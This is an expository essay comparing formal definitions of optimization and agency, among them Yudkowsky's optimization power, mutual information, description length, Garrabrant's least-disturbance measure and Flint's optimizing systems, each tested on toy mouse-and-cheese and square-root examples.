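# Defining optimization and agency by how beliefs, actions and outcomes are correlated

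## What a definition of optimization or agency has to do

Optimization, in the broad sense, is a process that moves some part of the world higher in some ordering of outcomes, as when a room gets closer to 20 degrees or a chess position gets closer to a win. An agent is a system whose actions we can explain by its beliefs and goals. People readily apply both words to thermostats, bacteria, companies and computer programs, but researchers have no generally accepted formal definition of either. In *Defining optimization*, the research group Dovetail remarks that people tend to feel they know optimization when they see it, but that it has proved hard to define.

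An optimizing system is a physical system that, taken as a whole, tends towards a small set of states. An optimizer is a part of a system that we can credit with the optimization. A heated room with a thermostat is an optimizing system, and the thermostat is the natural candidate for the optimizer. Dovetail's *Optimization* notes that researchers still define "optimization" in different ways.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) argues that this vagueness makes research on AI agents hard to reproduce, and that regulators need standard ways of evaluating such systems. The vagueness also hinders theory, because nobody can prove or refute a claim such as "every capable agent has a model of its surroundings" until someone has defined "agent".

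### Verdicts, degrees and minds

A definition of optimization or agency should let us work out, from a description of a system, whether the system qualifies. The wiki page *Comparison of terms related to agency* lists many of the test cases researchers use, including a thermostat, a plant, natural selection and a bottle cap. The definition must also rule some systems out. If we can choose whatever a system did as its target, then every system is a perfect optimizer, even a falling rock. Dovetail does not regard this trick as a serious threat, but a good definition has to block it. Dovetail also separates the definition from the methods for applying it, since a definition can settle a case in principle even if nobody can carry out the calculation.

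Most writers also want a definition to allow for degrees. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, compares a thermostat, a chess engine and a human, and asks what exactly increases from one to the next. The answer may be several things. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat, but they count at least eight dimensions of agency. The Go-playing program AlphaGo exceeds people on one of them, coherence, but has far fewer options to choose from. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities, including representation, planning and learning, and would profile each system on all seven instead of settling on one canonical definition. If they are right, a single score can capture only part of what people mean by agency, and two definitions that rank the same systems differently could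 both be measuring something real.

Finally, a definition should not assume a human mind. Chai and Railton's example of a low profile is the larva of a sponge. It has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, yet it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. A grain of sand in the same current might follow a similar path, and the definition has to distinguish the larva from the grain without referring to thoughts.

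*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular, because behaviour then becomes the mark of agency by default, and that behaviour can mislead about what happens inside a system. This objection is stronger against definitions based on observing a system in one setting than against those based on how it would behave if someone changed its surroundings. A system that behaves like an agent only by luck is likely to stop doing so after such changes.

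### From world to belief to action to outcome

Philosophers have an older account of action, developed for humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry traces it to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who held that to act intentionally is to act for a reason. On Davidson's early view, the reason consists of a desire and a belief. For example, someone opens the fridge because she wants milk and believes there is some inside. The standard theory adds that the desire and belief must cause the movement in the right way. Davidson shows why this condition is needed with the example of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, and the result matches what he wanted, but he has not acted, because they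 caused it only by unnerving him.

The theory is too demanding as an account of all agency, since it requires mental representations that simple organisms probably lack. The entry cites a proposal by Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) under which even bacteria are minimal agents, because they regulate their exchanges with their surroundings in ways that keep them alive. The formal proposals also don't require a mind, though they keep the roles of belief and desire. Any internal state that varies with the world can stand in for a belief, and an ordering of outcomes can stand in for a desire.

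That leaves three links to examine. The first is from world to belief, meaning that the system's state depends on the state of its surroundings. The second is from belief to action, and the third is from action to outcome. Each can fail separately. A mouse that cannot see or smell lacks the link from world to belief, and a paralysed mouse lacks the link from belief to action. A mouse behind glass lacks the link from action to outcome, because running towards the cheese does not affect whether it eats.

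*Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024), a primer on information measures, describes the same circuit with random variables. The state of the world affects a sensor. A memory, which serves as the controller, determines the action through a policy, a possibly random rule for choosing actions. The action and the present state of the world together determine the next state. Definitions of optimization and agency differ mainly in which part of this circuit they measure. Some measure only how good the outcome is, others measure how closely the action follows the state of the world, and others test whether the action would change if its consequences did.

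### Selection and control

Definitions also differ in the kind of process they describe. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued that the word "optimizer" covers two kinds, selection and control. Selection compares candidates directly. For example, simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm, repeatedly constructs and scores possible solutions, then outputs one answer. Only the final answer matters, and a poor candidate along the way does not spoil later ones. Control steers a single course of events. A heat-seeking missile uses sensor readings to adjust its flight, but it flies only one path, and every adjustment changes what it can do afterwards.

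This affects how we can measure optimization. A selection process has an explicit set of alternatives, so an observer can compare its output with a candidate drawn at random. The missile makes only one flight, so to say that few of its possible flights would have hit the target, an observer has to decide which flights were possible and how likely each was, and observers may disagree.

Real systems often combine selection and control. A chess program is a controller because it has one game to play and every move counts, but it picks its moves by searching through many. Natural selection is a selection process that produces controllers, such as animals. Demski admits to having no precise statement of the distinction and tries several. Quality of feedback doesn't separate the two, because a thermostat with perfect readings is still a controller. The best candidate is whether only the end result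 matters or each outcome along the way does, but by that test natural selection looks more like control. Demski comes to suspect that the terms may distinguish kinds of analysis more than kinds of object.

### The mouse and the measures

One small case of control can serve as a test for all the definitions. Cheese lies to the left or to the right of a mouse, with equal chance. The mouse sees where it is and moves left or right, going towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The example comes from MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, the paper that defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a score for how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than chance does. Three variants are useful beside this ordinary mouse:

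- the random mouse, which goes left or right with equal chance whatever it sees;
- the left-going mouse, which always goes left;
- the contrary mouse, which always moves away from the cheese.

The definitions draw on a handful of standard quantities. Entropy is the average uncertainty of a random variable X:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural logarithms. One bit is about 0.69 nats. The position of the cheese has an entropy of 1 bit, and the roll of a fair die has an entropy of log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

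Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average entropy left in X once Y is known. *Summary of Information Theoretic Quantities* (Ince, Panzeri and Schultz, 2015) illustrates this with a die under a cup. If someone peeks and reports that the number is even, the six possibilities shrink to three and the entropy falls from 2.58 bits to 1.58, so the report supplies 1 bit. Mutual information is symmetric in X and Y, and it is zero exactly when they are independent.

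The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly a distribution Q serves as a description of what in fact follows P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2017) gives the example of a player who believes that the four suits in a very large deck are equally common, when someone has removed all the black cards. The divergence of the true distribution from the player's beliefs is 1 bit per card. Under those beliefs, the probability of drawing 100 red cards in a row is 2 to the power −100, or about 10⁻³⁰. Divergence is not symmetric. If the player believed the deck was all red but drew from a full one, the divergence would be infinite, because the player would have given black cards a probability of zero. Mutual information is the divergence of the true joint distribution of two variables from the one they would have if they were independent.

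A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, so that a system with those preferences favours whatever has the higher expected number. The numbers have no natural zero or unit. Levine states von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that preferences satisfying four axioms determine the utility function u only up to replacement by au + b, with a positive. If cheese has utility +1 and no cheese −1, the ordinary mouse's expected utility is 0.6 and the random mouse's is 0. If the utilities are 1 and 0 instead, the expected utilities are 0.8 and 0.5. The ranking stays the same, but the difference and ratio between the two values change, so a measure of optimization that is just expected utility depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

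An intervention sets a variable from outside, whereas an observation leaves it to its usual causes. In Levine's example, seeing smoke is evidence of fire, but switching on a smoke machine is not. An observer who sees the ordinary mouse go left should believe with probability 0.8 that the cheese is on the left. An experimenter who carries the mouse left learns nothing about the cheese, so the probability stays at 0.5.

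### What mutual information registers

The correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to +1, is the familiar measure of how two things vary together. Chodrow prefers mutual information because it detects every kind of statistical dependence, not only the linear kind, and because it is never zero for variables that depend on each other. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be at −1, 0 or +1, and an animal at 0 jumps unless the cheese is also at 0. Whether the animal jumps depends completely on where the cheese is, yet the correlation coefficient is zero because left and right cancel out. The mutual information is 0.92 bits. Mutual information also needs no numerical scale, so it applies to outcomes that are only labels.

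However, Chodrow notes that the coefficient is fairly easy to estimate from data, while mutual information requires a good estimate of the whole joint distribution, and it is hard to tell whether its true value is zero or just very small. This difficulty doesn't arise with the mice, since their probabilities are given, but it could matter a good deal with a real animal.

For each mouse, the mutual information between cheese and movement is the entropy of the movement minus the entropy that remains once you know where the cheese is. All columns except the first are in bits.

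| Mouse | Chance of moving towards the cheese | Entropy of movement | Entropy left when cheese is known | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Random | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Left-going | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrary | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The calculation above classes each movement as "left" or "right". If we classed movements as "towards" or "away" from the cheese instead, the ordinary mouse would score zero, because it goes towards the cheese equally often whichever side the cheese is on. Even in this small example, the result depends on how the observer describes the action.

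The contrary mouse gets the highest score in the table, as would a mouse that never missed the cheese. Mutual information ignores direction, so swapping the labels "left" and "right" on every movement leaves it unchanged. A correlation coefficient would distinguish the two mice, giving −1 for the contrary mouse and +1 for the other. MacDermott and colleagues accept the same feature in MEG because a mouse that always misses is no more likely to be doing so by accident than one that always succeeds. That is a fair defence of a measure of how far behaviour is organized around the cheese, but not of a measure of optimization, which needs to rank outcomes from worse to better.

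We can also learn more about some links than others from the scores. Information cannot increase as it passes along a chain, a result Chodrow presents as the data processing inequality. If the ordinary mouse's belief is the only route from cheese to movement, that belief must therefore carry at least 0.28 bits about the cheese. A score of zero doesn't show whether a mouse has information about the cheese, because the left-going mouse may be blind, or it may see the cheese and go left anyway. The scores don't measure the link from action to outcome, since the ordinary mouse would still score 0.28 bits with a pane of glass between it and the cheese.

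## Optimization as reaching an improbably good outcome

Mutual information ignores how good the outcome is. In 2008 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a well-known measure of optimization that depends only on the outcome. It measures how improbable an outcome at least as good would be without the optimizer.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn because he doesn't know the streets, but he can predict that the car will reach the airport, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town. He needs to know only that the friend wants him to catch his flight and can find the way. Similarly, a weak chess player can't guess Garry Kasparov's next move any better than a lesser grandmaster's, but can still expect Kasparov to win. By contrast, predicting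 where a billiard ball will stop usually requires following it through every collision. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization is based on how few of the possible drives would end at the airport, while Alex Flint's rival definition is based on the car arriving from any starting point.

### The score in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky starts from a ranking of the outcomes and a baseline distribution p. To score an outcome x, add up the baseline probabilities of all outcomes that rank at least as high as x, and take minus the logarithm:

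OP(x) = −log₂ Σ p(y), summed over every y that ranks at least as high as x

With eight equally likely outcomes, the best one scores 3 bits, the second best 2 bits and the worst 0. Each additional bit halves the target's probability, so hitting a one-in-a-million target scores about 20 bits. If the drive to the airport passes ten junctions with three exits each, only one sequence of turns might get there in time. In that case, the friend who finds it scores 10 × log₂ 3, or about 16 bits, against a baseline of random turns. Researchers dispute who should supply the baseline, but the score can be calculated once it is chosen.

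An observer who doesn't know the ranking has to infer it, which again makes it possible to declare that whatever happened was the target. Suppose a coin is flipped 30 times and produces a patternless sequence. Anyone could call that sequence the coin's goal and credit the coin with 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky addresses this by counting the length of the goal's description. Stating this goal also takes 30 bits, so describing the coin as goal-seeking is no shorter than listing the results. Ascribing a goal is worthwhile only if it saves more bits in predicting events than are needed to state the goal.

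Yudkowsky also interprets the score as how surprised you would be by a result this good if you believed there was no optimizer, so a high score is evidence of one. A commenter objected that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values. The sum includes outcomes better than the one that occurred, while the strength of the evidence depends on how probable the actual outcome is with an optimizer and without one. If any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. The score still measures how small a target the system hit, but the objection is correct that it doesn't measure the strength of the evidence. A mouse that reaches the cheese once scores 1 bit, but that success is only 1.6 times as probable for the ordinary mouse as for the random one, which is 0.68 bits of evidence.

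Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) raised another worry, that the bits measure how hard a solution is to find rather than how good it is. An AI might find a plan that is ten thousand bits harder to find than any human plan but only slightly better. Some people who replied saw this as a virtue. If half of all solutions already achieve 0.99 of the best possible value, the problem itself leaves hardly any room for another hundred bits to improve the outcome.

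An improbably good outcome is "hard to find" only for a searcher who guesses at random. One commenter compared subtraction with satisfiability, the task of finding values for the variables in a logical formula that make it true. The two tasks can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed in each, yet subtraction is quick and a large satisfiability problem can take an enormous amount of computation. Yudkowsky deliberately leaves effort out of his measure. In his earlier post *Optimization* (2008), he suggests dividing optimization power by the resources used, and calls the result intelligence.

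### Scoring a policy

With random movement as the baseline, a mouse has a 0.5 probability of eating. A mouse that reaches the cheese therefore scores 1 bit, while one that misses scores 0 because every outcome is at least as good as missing. Each score is for a single run, so the random mouse also scores 1 bit whenever it happens to reach the cheese.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), by Matt MacDermott, the first author of the MEG paper, and a co-author, scores an action with uncertain results by averaging the scores of its possible results. The ordinary mouse then averages 0.8 bits, the contrary mouse 0, and a mouse that never misses 1 bit. The score now depends on direction, as it should. But the random mouse and the left-going mouse both average 0.5 bits, although they do no better than the baseline.

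The surplus arises because successes add bits to the score but failures don't subtract any. It grows with the number of outcomes. A random draw from eight equally likely outcomes averages 1.09 bits, and the average approaches 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits, as the number of outcomes increases. The researcher Alex Altair noticed the problem in his draft *Introduction to optimization* (2023). He compares the score to voltage, where only the difference between two points has a physical meaning, and expects to rely on differences between states. In a companion draft, *The optimization toolbox* (2023), he proposes subtracting the average score of the system's default behaviour. For the mice this means subtracting 0.5, which leaves the ordinary mouse with 0.3 bits, the random and left-going mice with 0, and the contrary mouse with −0.5.

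In both 2008 posts, Yudkowsky writes that judging a plan with uncertain results requires a utility function. Instead of averaging, he asks how many of the possible plans would have at least as high an expected utility. This is the strongest version of his measure. We can apply it to the mice by describing each policy with two probabilities of going towards the cheese, one for when it is on the left and one for when it is on the right, and treating all such pairs as equally likely. Only 8% of policies do at least as well as the ordinary mouse's, so that mouse scores 3.64 bits. The random mouse scores 1 bit and the contrary mouse 0.

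With a spread-out measure like this one, a policy with higher expected utility always gets a higher score, and the score does not depend on the units of utility. However, the observer must also choose a measure over plans, which is a second arbitrary choice. If only the four deterministic policies count (always left, always right, towards the cheese, away from it), the ordinary mouse scores 2 bits, the same as a mouse that never misses. Yudkowsky adds that an observer who knows less than the system will underestimate it, and that the main sign of this is that the system regularly does better than the observer expected.

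### What a ranking leaves out

A ranking records which of two outcomes is better but not by how much. With three equally likely outcomes, the second best scores 0.58 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst.

MacDermott and his co-author give an example where this makes the averaged measure misleading. The three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the second outcome, and another gives an even chance of the first or the third.

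| | Expected utility | Average score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Utility 3 for certain | 3 | 0.58 |
| Even chance of 0 or 4 | 2 | 0.79 |
| Baseline | 2.33 | 0.72 |

The gamble gets the highest score, although its expected utility is below even the baseline. Subtracting the baseline average doesn't help, since the safe action then scores −0.14 bits and the gamble 0.07. The mistake arises because averaging the scores treats them as utilities. The three outcomes score 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits, so the step from second to best counts for more than the step from worst to second, although it adds less utility.

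The obvious remedy is to put utilities into the formula. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring each outcome's utility from the worst outcome upwards. It then calculates the share of the baseline's expected utility, on that scale, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached, and takes minus the logarithm of that share. The score doesn't depend on the zero or unit of utility, but it does depend on which outcome is the worst. Adding a worse outcome that has no chance of happening can change the score of every original outcome except the worst of them, which stays at 0.

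As such a catastrophe gets worse, the score approaches Yudkowsky's original score, not an arbitrarily low value as the paper claims. In the example above, the best outcome scores 0.81 bits, and adding an impossible outcome with utility −1000 raises this to 1.58. The paper's objection still holds, because an outcome that cannot occur should not affect the score. The formula has a worse fault in the mice example. With only two outcomes, all the utility above the worst comes from success, so success scores 0 bits and every mouse scores zero.

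### Expected utility as code length

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, uses data compression to convert utilities into bits. An efficient code gives short labels to common things and long labels to rare ones, as Morse code uses a single dot for the letter "e". In the best code for a distribution q, outcome x takes −log₂ q(x) bits. Wentworth chooses a q that makes desirable outcomes probable, whether or not they are common in reality. If you want a house, q gives a high probability to a finished house and a low one to piles of lumber. Building the house then shortens the description of the site under this code.

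To derive the equivalence, take a finite set of outcomes with utilities u(x) and define

q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z = Σ 2^u(x)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose an action produces outcomes with distribution p_a. The average code length, or cross-entropy, is then

H(p_a, q) = −Σ p_a(x) log₂ q(x) = −Σ p_a(x) u(x) + log₂ Z

The last term is the same for every action, so the action with the highest expected utility also has the shortest average description.

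This result is exact, but the number of bits depends on the units of utility. If eating has utility 1 and not eating 0, then q gives eating a probability of 2/3. The average description takes 0.78 bits for the ordinary mouse and 1.08 for the random one, a saving of 0.3 bits. If the utilities are +1 and −1 instead, q gives eating a probability of 0.8, the averages are 0.72 and 1.32 bits, and the saving doubles to 0.6, even though the mice behave as before. Wentworth points out that each utility function corresponds to a family of distributions, one for every positive scaling. MacDermott and his co-author conclude that the extra bits are only extra units of utility, and so cannot measure an amount of optimization.

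Wentworth's main interest is in what the equivalence says about goals. Cross-entropy splits into two parts:

H(p_a, q) = H(p_a) + D(p_a‖q)

A system that maximizes expected utility therefore makes the world more predictable, makes it resemble q, or trades one against the other. With utilities of +1 and −1, the ordinary mouse matches q perfectly, since it eats with probability 0.8. A mouse that never misses matches q less well, but its average description is shorter, at 0.32 bits, because its outcome is certain. So "make the world look like q" accurately summarizes the goal only when the entropy cannot change. Wentworth mentions thermodynamics as one such case and shows how to redescribe other problems so that their entropy is fixed too. For example, if the choice is between using a coin flip and using a die roll, the state of the world can include both results, so the entropy is the same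 whichever is used.

### Six conditions and what satisfies them

Later in 2023, MacDermott and his co-author stopped trying formulas one by one and wrote down what any formula should satisfy. They considered scores that depend on the baseline p, the distribution p_a that an action achieves, and the utility function u, with a finite set of outcomes. They asked for six things:

- The score varies continuously with p, p_a and u.
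- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
- Adding the same constant to every utility leaves the score unchanged.
- If expected utility is the same as under the baseline, the score is zero.
- Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
- The score of a mixture of two distributions is the same mixture of their scores.

They also asked, informally, that the measure be "interesting and not weird", so that it could give insights that are hard to get directly from expected utility.

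The six formal conditions leave very little room. The condition on mixtures means that every outcome x has a score f(x) of its own, and that the score of an action is the average Σ p_a(x) f(x). Since higher expected utility has to mean a higher score, averages of f must rank all distributions exactly as averages of u do. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, f must then equal au + b, with a positive. The baseline has to score zero, which makes b equal to −a times the baseline's expected utility. The result is

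OP = a × (expected utility achieved − expected utility under the baseline)

The factor a can depend on the baseline and on u, but it must vary continuously and cancel any change in the units of utility. For example, doubling every utility must halve a.

The conditions are consistent with one another, but only a rescaled gain in expected utility satisfies them. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had proposed one such rescaling, which divides the gain by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, as long as that isn't zero. The ordinary mouse then scores 0.6. This is a sensible way to report the size of an effect, but it ranks a system's possible actions just as expected utility does. MacDermott and his co-author call the result moderately strong evidence that no measure can meet all their wishes, though some subtler choice of a might still prove interesting.

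Yudkowsky's averaged score meets the two conditions on units and the one on mixtures, but fails the other three. It fails continuity because an outcome's score drops abruptly when a slightly worse outcome improves enough to tie with it. The mice and gamble examples above show the other two failures.

### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, suggested giving up the condition on mixtures. His idea starts from the disturbance that an action causes, meaning how far it moves the world from the baseline, for better or worse. The amount of optimization is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least the same expected utility. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the measure of disturbance, this gives

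OP = min D(p‖p′), over all p′ with at least the expected utility of p_a

A system gets no credit for changing the probabilities of outcomes more than its expected utility requires. In the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4, an action that makes the second outcome certain has an expected utility of 3 but departs completely from the baseline. The probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 have the same expected utility and are only 0.14 bits away from the baseline, so the action scores 0.14 bits.

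If an action lowers expected utility, its score is the negative of the smallest disturbance needed to bring expected utility back to the baseline. The gamble scores −0.02 bits, so the two actions are now in the right order.

For the ordinary mouse, the nearest distribution that does as well is the mouse's own, which gives eating a probability of 0.8. Its divergence from the baseline is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.2), or 0.32 bits. The table compares the measures and adds a mouse that never misses as a fifth case.

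| Mouse | Yudkowsky's score, averaged (bits) | Same, minus baseline average (bits) | Utility gain in standard deviations | Garrabrant's measure (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left-going | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrary | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Never misses | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | infinite |

None of these measures distinguishes the random mouse from the left-going one, because both mice eat half the time and the measures use only the outcome.

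Without the condition on mixtures, a mixture's score can differ from the average of its parts' scores. Suppose a mouse behaves like the ordinary mouse on half of all days and like the random mouse on the rest. It eats 65% of the time, and Garrabrant's measure gives it 0.07 bits, not the 0.16 bits halfway between the two mice's scores. So only a whole distribution has a score, not a single outcome. MacDermott and his co-author compare this to having a notion of entropy without a notion of the information in one message. They see it as a serious loss only for someone committed to the analogy with information theory.

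Certain success scores infinity because of the order of the distributions in the divergence. D(p‖p′) is infinite whenever p′ gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under p. With the order reversed, D(p′‖p) gives the ordinary mouse 0.28 bits and the mouse that never misses 1 bit. In this order, the least disturbance that guarantees an outcome ranked at least as high as x is −log₂ of the baseline probability of such outcomes, which is Yudkowsky's score for x. Yudkowsky's score is therefore also a least disturbance, but its target is a guaranteed rank rather than the expected utility used in Garrabrant's measure.

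### Rankings or utilities

Altair thinks that the search for a utility-based measure confuses two subjects. In his draft, optimization occurs when the state of a system moves up an ordering over time, and this ordering is "emphatically not a utility function". In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he says that agents need utilities because they have to choose between gambles. Suppose five states rank A < B < C < D < E, and a system in state C has to choose between two gambles. One gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and the other a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ordering isn't enough to decide between them, because the choice depends on how much better E is than D and how much worse A is than B. In Altair's view, natural selection just moves up an ordering without weighing gambles, and so does gradient descent, the standard method for training neural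 networks, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters in whatever direction reduces its error.

MacDermott was not sure the line falls there. A ball that rolls down a hill might settle in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, and one could express those frequencies as weights on the outcomes. He conceded that it would be somewhat circular to infer a utility function from the ball's behaviour and then measure its optimization by that function. Altair replied that he works with deterministic systems, which follow a single course, so the question of frequency doesn't arise.

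*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that nearly every interesting environment is uncertain in practice, and that an ordering alone then cannot show which of two agents optimizes better. The claim about orderings is slightly too strong, because an agent that is at least as likely as another to reach every level of the ordering or higher does at least as well under any utilities that fit the ordering. This rule always applies to the mice, because they have only two outcomes. It doesn't apply to Altair's two gambles, because one is more likely to reach at least B and the other is more likely to reach E.

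The post's other main argument is harder to answer. Altair can compare agents in an uncertain environment by converting ranks into bits and averaging them, but this amounts to maximizing the expected value of a function on states. The ordering then has utilities, which the baseline determines. The gamble with utilities 0, 3 and 4 shows how badly utilities set by the baseline can fit the system's preferences. Even under certainty, if one agent brings about a good state early and lets it decay while another improves things slowly, someone has to decide when to compare them. Altair answers that only the later state counts, and that anything of value in the past, such as a memory of it, will show up in that state.

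An ordering of outcomes is therefore enough to tell whether a particular run ended higher than it began, and adding a baseline gives that run a score in bits. Scoring a policy whose results vary requires utilities. If none are specified, averaging the bits implicitly uses utilities set by the baseline.

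## Optimization as convergence on a target despite disturbance

Yudkowsky's measure requires an observer to supply a baseline. Alex Flint, another AI safety researcher, replaces the baseline with an experiment. The experimenter starts a system in many different states, disturbs it along the way, and checks whether it still ends up in the same small set of states.

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Flint defines an optimizing system as a closed physical system that tends to move from any state in a broad set, the basin of attraction, into a much smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it on the way. "Closed" means the system includes whatever drives the change. When people build a house, the system contains the builders, their food and the blueprint as well as the bricks. If someone takes down a wall, the builders put it up again.

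### Computing the square root of two

Flint's first example is a short program that finds √2 by gradient descent. The program looks for the number x that minimizes (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is √2. At each step it computes the slope of this function, 4x(x² − 2), and moves its current estimate a little way downhill:

new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

The first estimate is 1, where the slope is −4, so the second estimate is 1.004 and the third is about 1.008. Close to √2, each step removes about 1.6% of the remaining error. After about 1,300 steps the slope is nearly zero, and the program stops at 1.41421356.

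Suppose someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running. The slope there is 84, so the next estimate is 2.916, and the estimates then fall towards √2 from above. The program takes longer, but its answer differs by only about a billionth. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote a central variable mid-calculation.

The basin of attraction is smaller than Flint claims, because it does not include every number that the variable can hold. Any value between 0 and about 15.8 leads back to √2, but −1 leads to −√2, and 0 stops the program because the slope there is zero. Above about 22.4, each step overshoots so far that the estimates grow without limit. The program is also robust only to changes in the estimate. If someone set the step size to zero, it would run forever without improving the estimate. These limits do not undermine the definition,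 which requires the basin to be broad but not unlimited.

### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint compares optimizing systems on three scales. One is robustness, which is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. A ball in a valley reaches the bottom even if someone moves or pushes it, but not if someone builds a barrier across the slope. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so Flint calls the system with the robot more robust.

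The robot also makes the system fragile in new ways. Hardly any microscopic change would stop a ball from rolling downhill, but a single flipped bit could disable the robot or make it carry the ball uphill. So whether the robot makes the system more robust overall depends on how we weigh barriers against flipped bits.

Duality is how clearly a system divides into an optimizer and a part that the optimizer acts on. The robot and the ball divide clearly, and Flint gives a tree as an example of a system that doesn't. In a highly dual system, the part being optimized can often survive disturbances that would disable the optimizer. This is only a rule of thumb, because an AI that could survive the loss of one of its servers would still be the optimizer, as one commenter pointed out and Flint agreed.

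A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target while leaving it just as robust. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot take the ball somewhere else. Without the robot, no microscopic change would give the ball a different target, because someone would have to reshape the valley.

### Billiard balls, a satellite, a bottle cap and a liver

Flint gives moving billiard balls as an example of a system that fails the definition. If one ball is shifted, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement. A satellite in orbit fails too, because a push puts it into a new orbit and it doesn't tend to return to the old one.

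Both verdicts depend on the choice of target, and Flint's definition gives a clear answer only once the target is specified. Billiard balls don't tend towards any particular arrangement, but friction always brings them to rest, and the states in which every ball is at rest are a tiny part of all the possible combinations of position and speed. The billiard table therefore counts as an optimizing system if the target is "at rest". Similarly, a satellite in a low orbit loses height to air resistance, so satellites that start in a wide range of orbits tend to end up as wreckage on the ground.

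Daniel Filan, in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, had already used two cases to test definitions under which a system optimizes whatever would be much lower if the system were absent or did something random. Much more water would escape from a bottle without its cap, yet the cap is just a rigid object. Filan credits this example to Abram Demski and admits that it isn't decisive, because Yudkowsky can reply that "rigid object of this shape" describes the cap more simply than "optimizer" does. That reply doesn't work for a liver, which is hard to describe simply. A person could not earn money without a working liver, but it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing a bank balance.

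Flint's definition correctly excludes a capped bottle of water. The cap keeps water in but doesn't bring back any that gets out, so the basin is no larger than the target set. One commenter imagined a cap that let water molecules in but not out. All the water in a sealed room would then end up in the bottle, so the bottle and room together would be an optimizing system. Physics rules out such a cap unless it has a source of power, but the definition is right to treat the two caps differently, because only the one-way cap would gather water.

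Flint's treatment of the liver is less satisfying. The person and the economy together form an optimizing system, because the person can overcome many obstacles to making money. Flint compares asking whether the liver is the part doing the optimizing to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Filan replied that a liver is clearly an optimizer, since it helps keep the body stable, and that the question was whether it optimizes income. The answer should be no, but Flint's approach doesn't give that answer.

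We can find the answer by applying disturbances and watching the liver itself. The liver responds to changes in blood chemistry in ways that tend to reverse them, but it carries on as before if someone empties the bank account. A commenter on Filan's post suggested a similar criterion, that an optimizer must be able to sense what it optimizes.

Filan also wanted a definition that refers to a system's internal workings, so that people could tell from a program's code whether it optimizes anything before they risk running it. Flint's definition doesn't always allow this. We can work out the basin of the square root program from its code, but for a complicated program, the only practical way to find the basin may be to run it.

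### Giving the mouse several moves

A program could minimize a suitable function by solving an equation for the point where the slope is zero. It would never improve on an earlier guess, so there would be no gradual progress to disturb. One commenter asked why this shouldn't count as optimization. Another replied that it does, because the memory cell that holds the answer could contain anything at the start and contains the solution at the end. But by that standard, every program that reliably writes a fixed answer is an optimizing system, including one that just sets a variable to zero.

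The mouse has the same problem, since it makes only one move. To apply Flint's definition, we can put it in a corridor with positions numbered 0 to 10 and the cheese at one end. At each step the ordinary mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Otherwise it moves away, or stays put if it is already at the far wall. A mouse that reaches the cheese stops there. An experimenter can pick up the mouse or move the cheese to the other end.

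The ordinary mouse takes about 8 moves on average from the middle and 16 from the far end. If the experimenter moves the cheese, the mouse turns round. The table gives the results for 30 moves.

| Mouse | Where it reliably ends up | Chance of reaching the cheese from the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | At the cheese | Over 99% |
| Random | Nowhere in particular | 36% |
| Left-going | At the left end | 50% |
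| Contrary | At the end away from the cheese | 0% |

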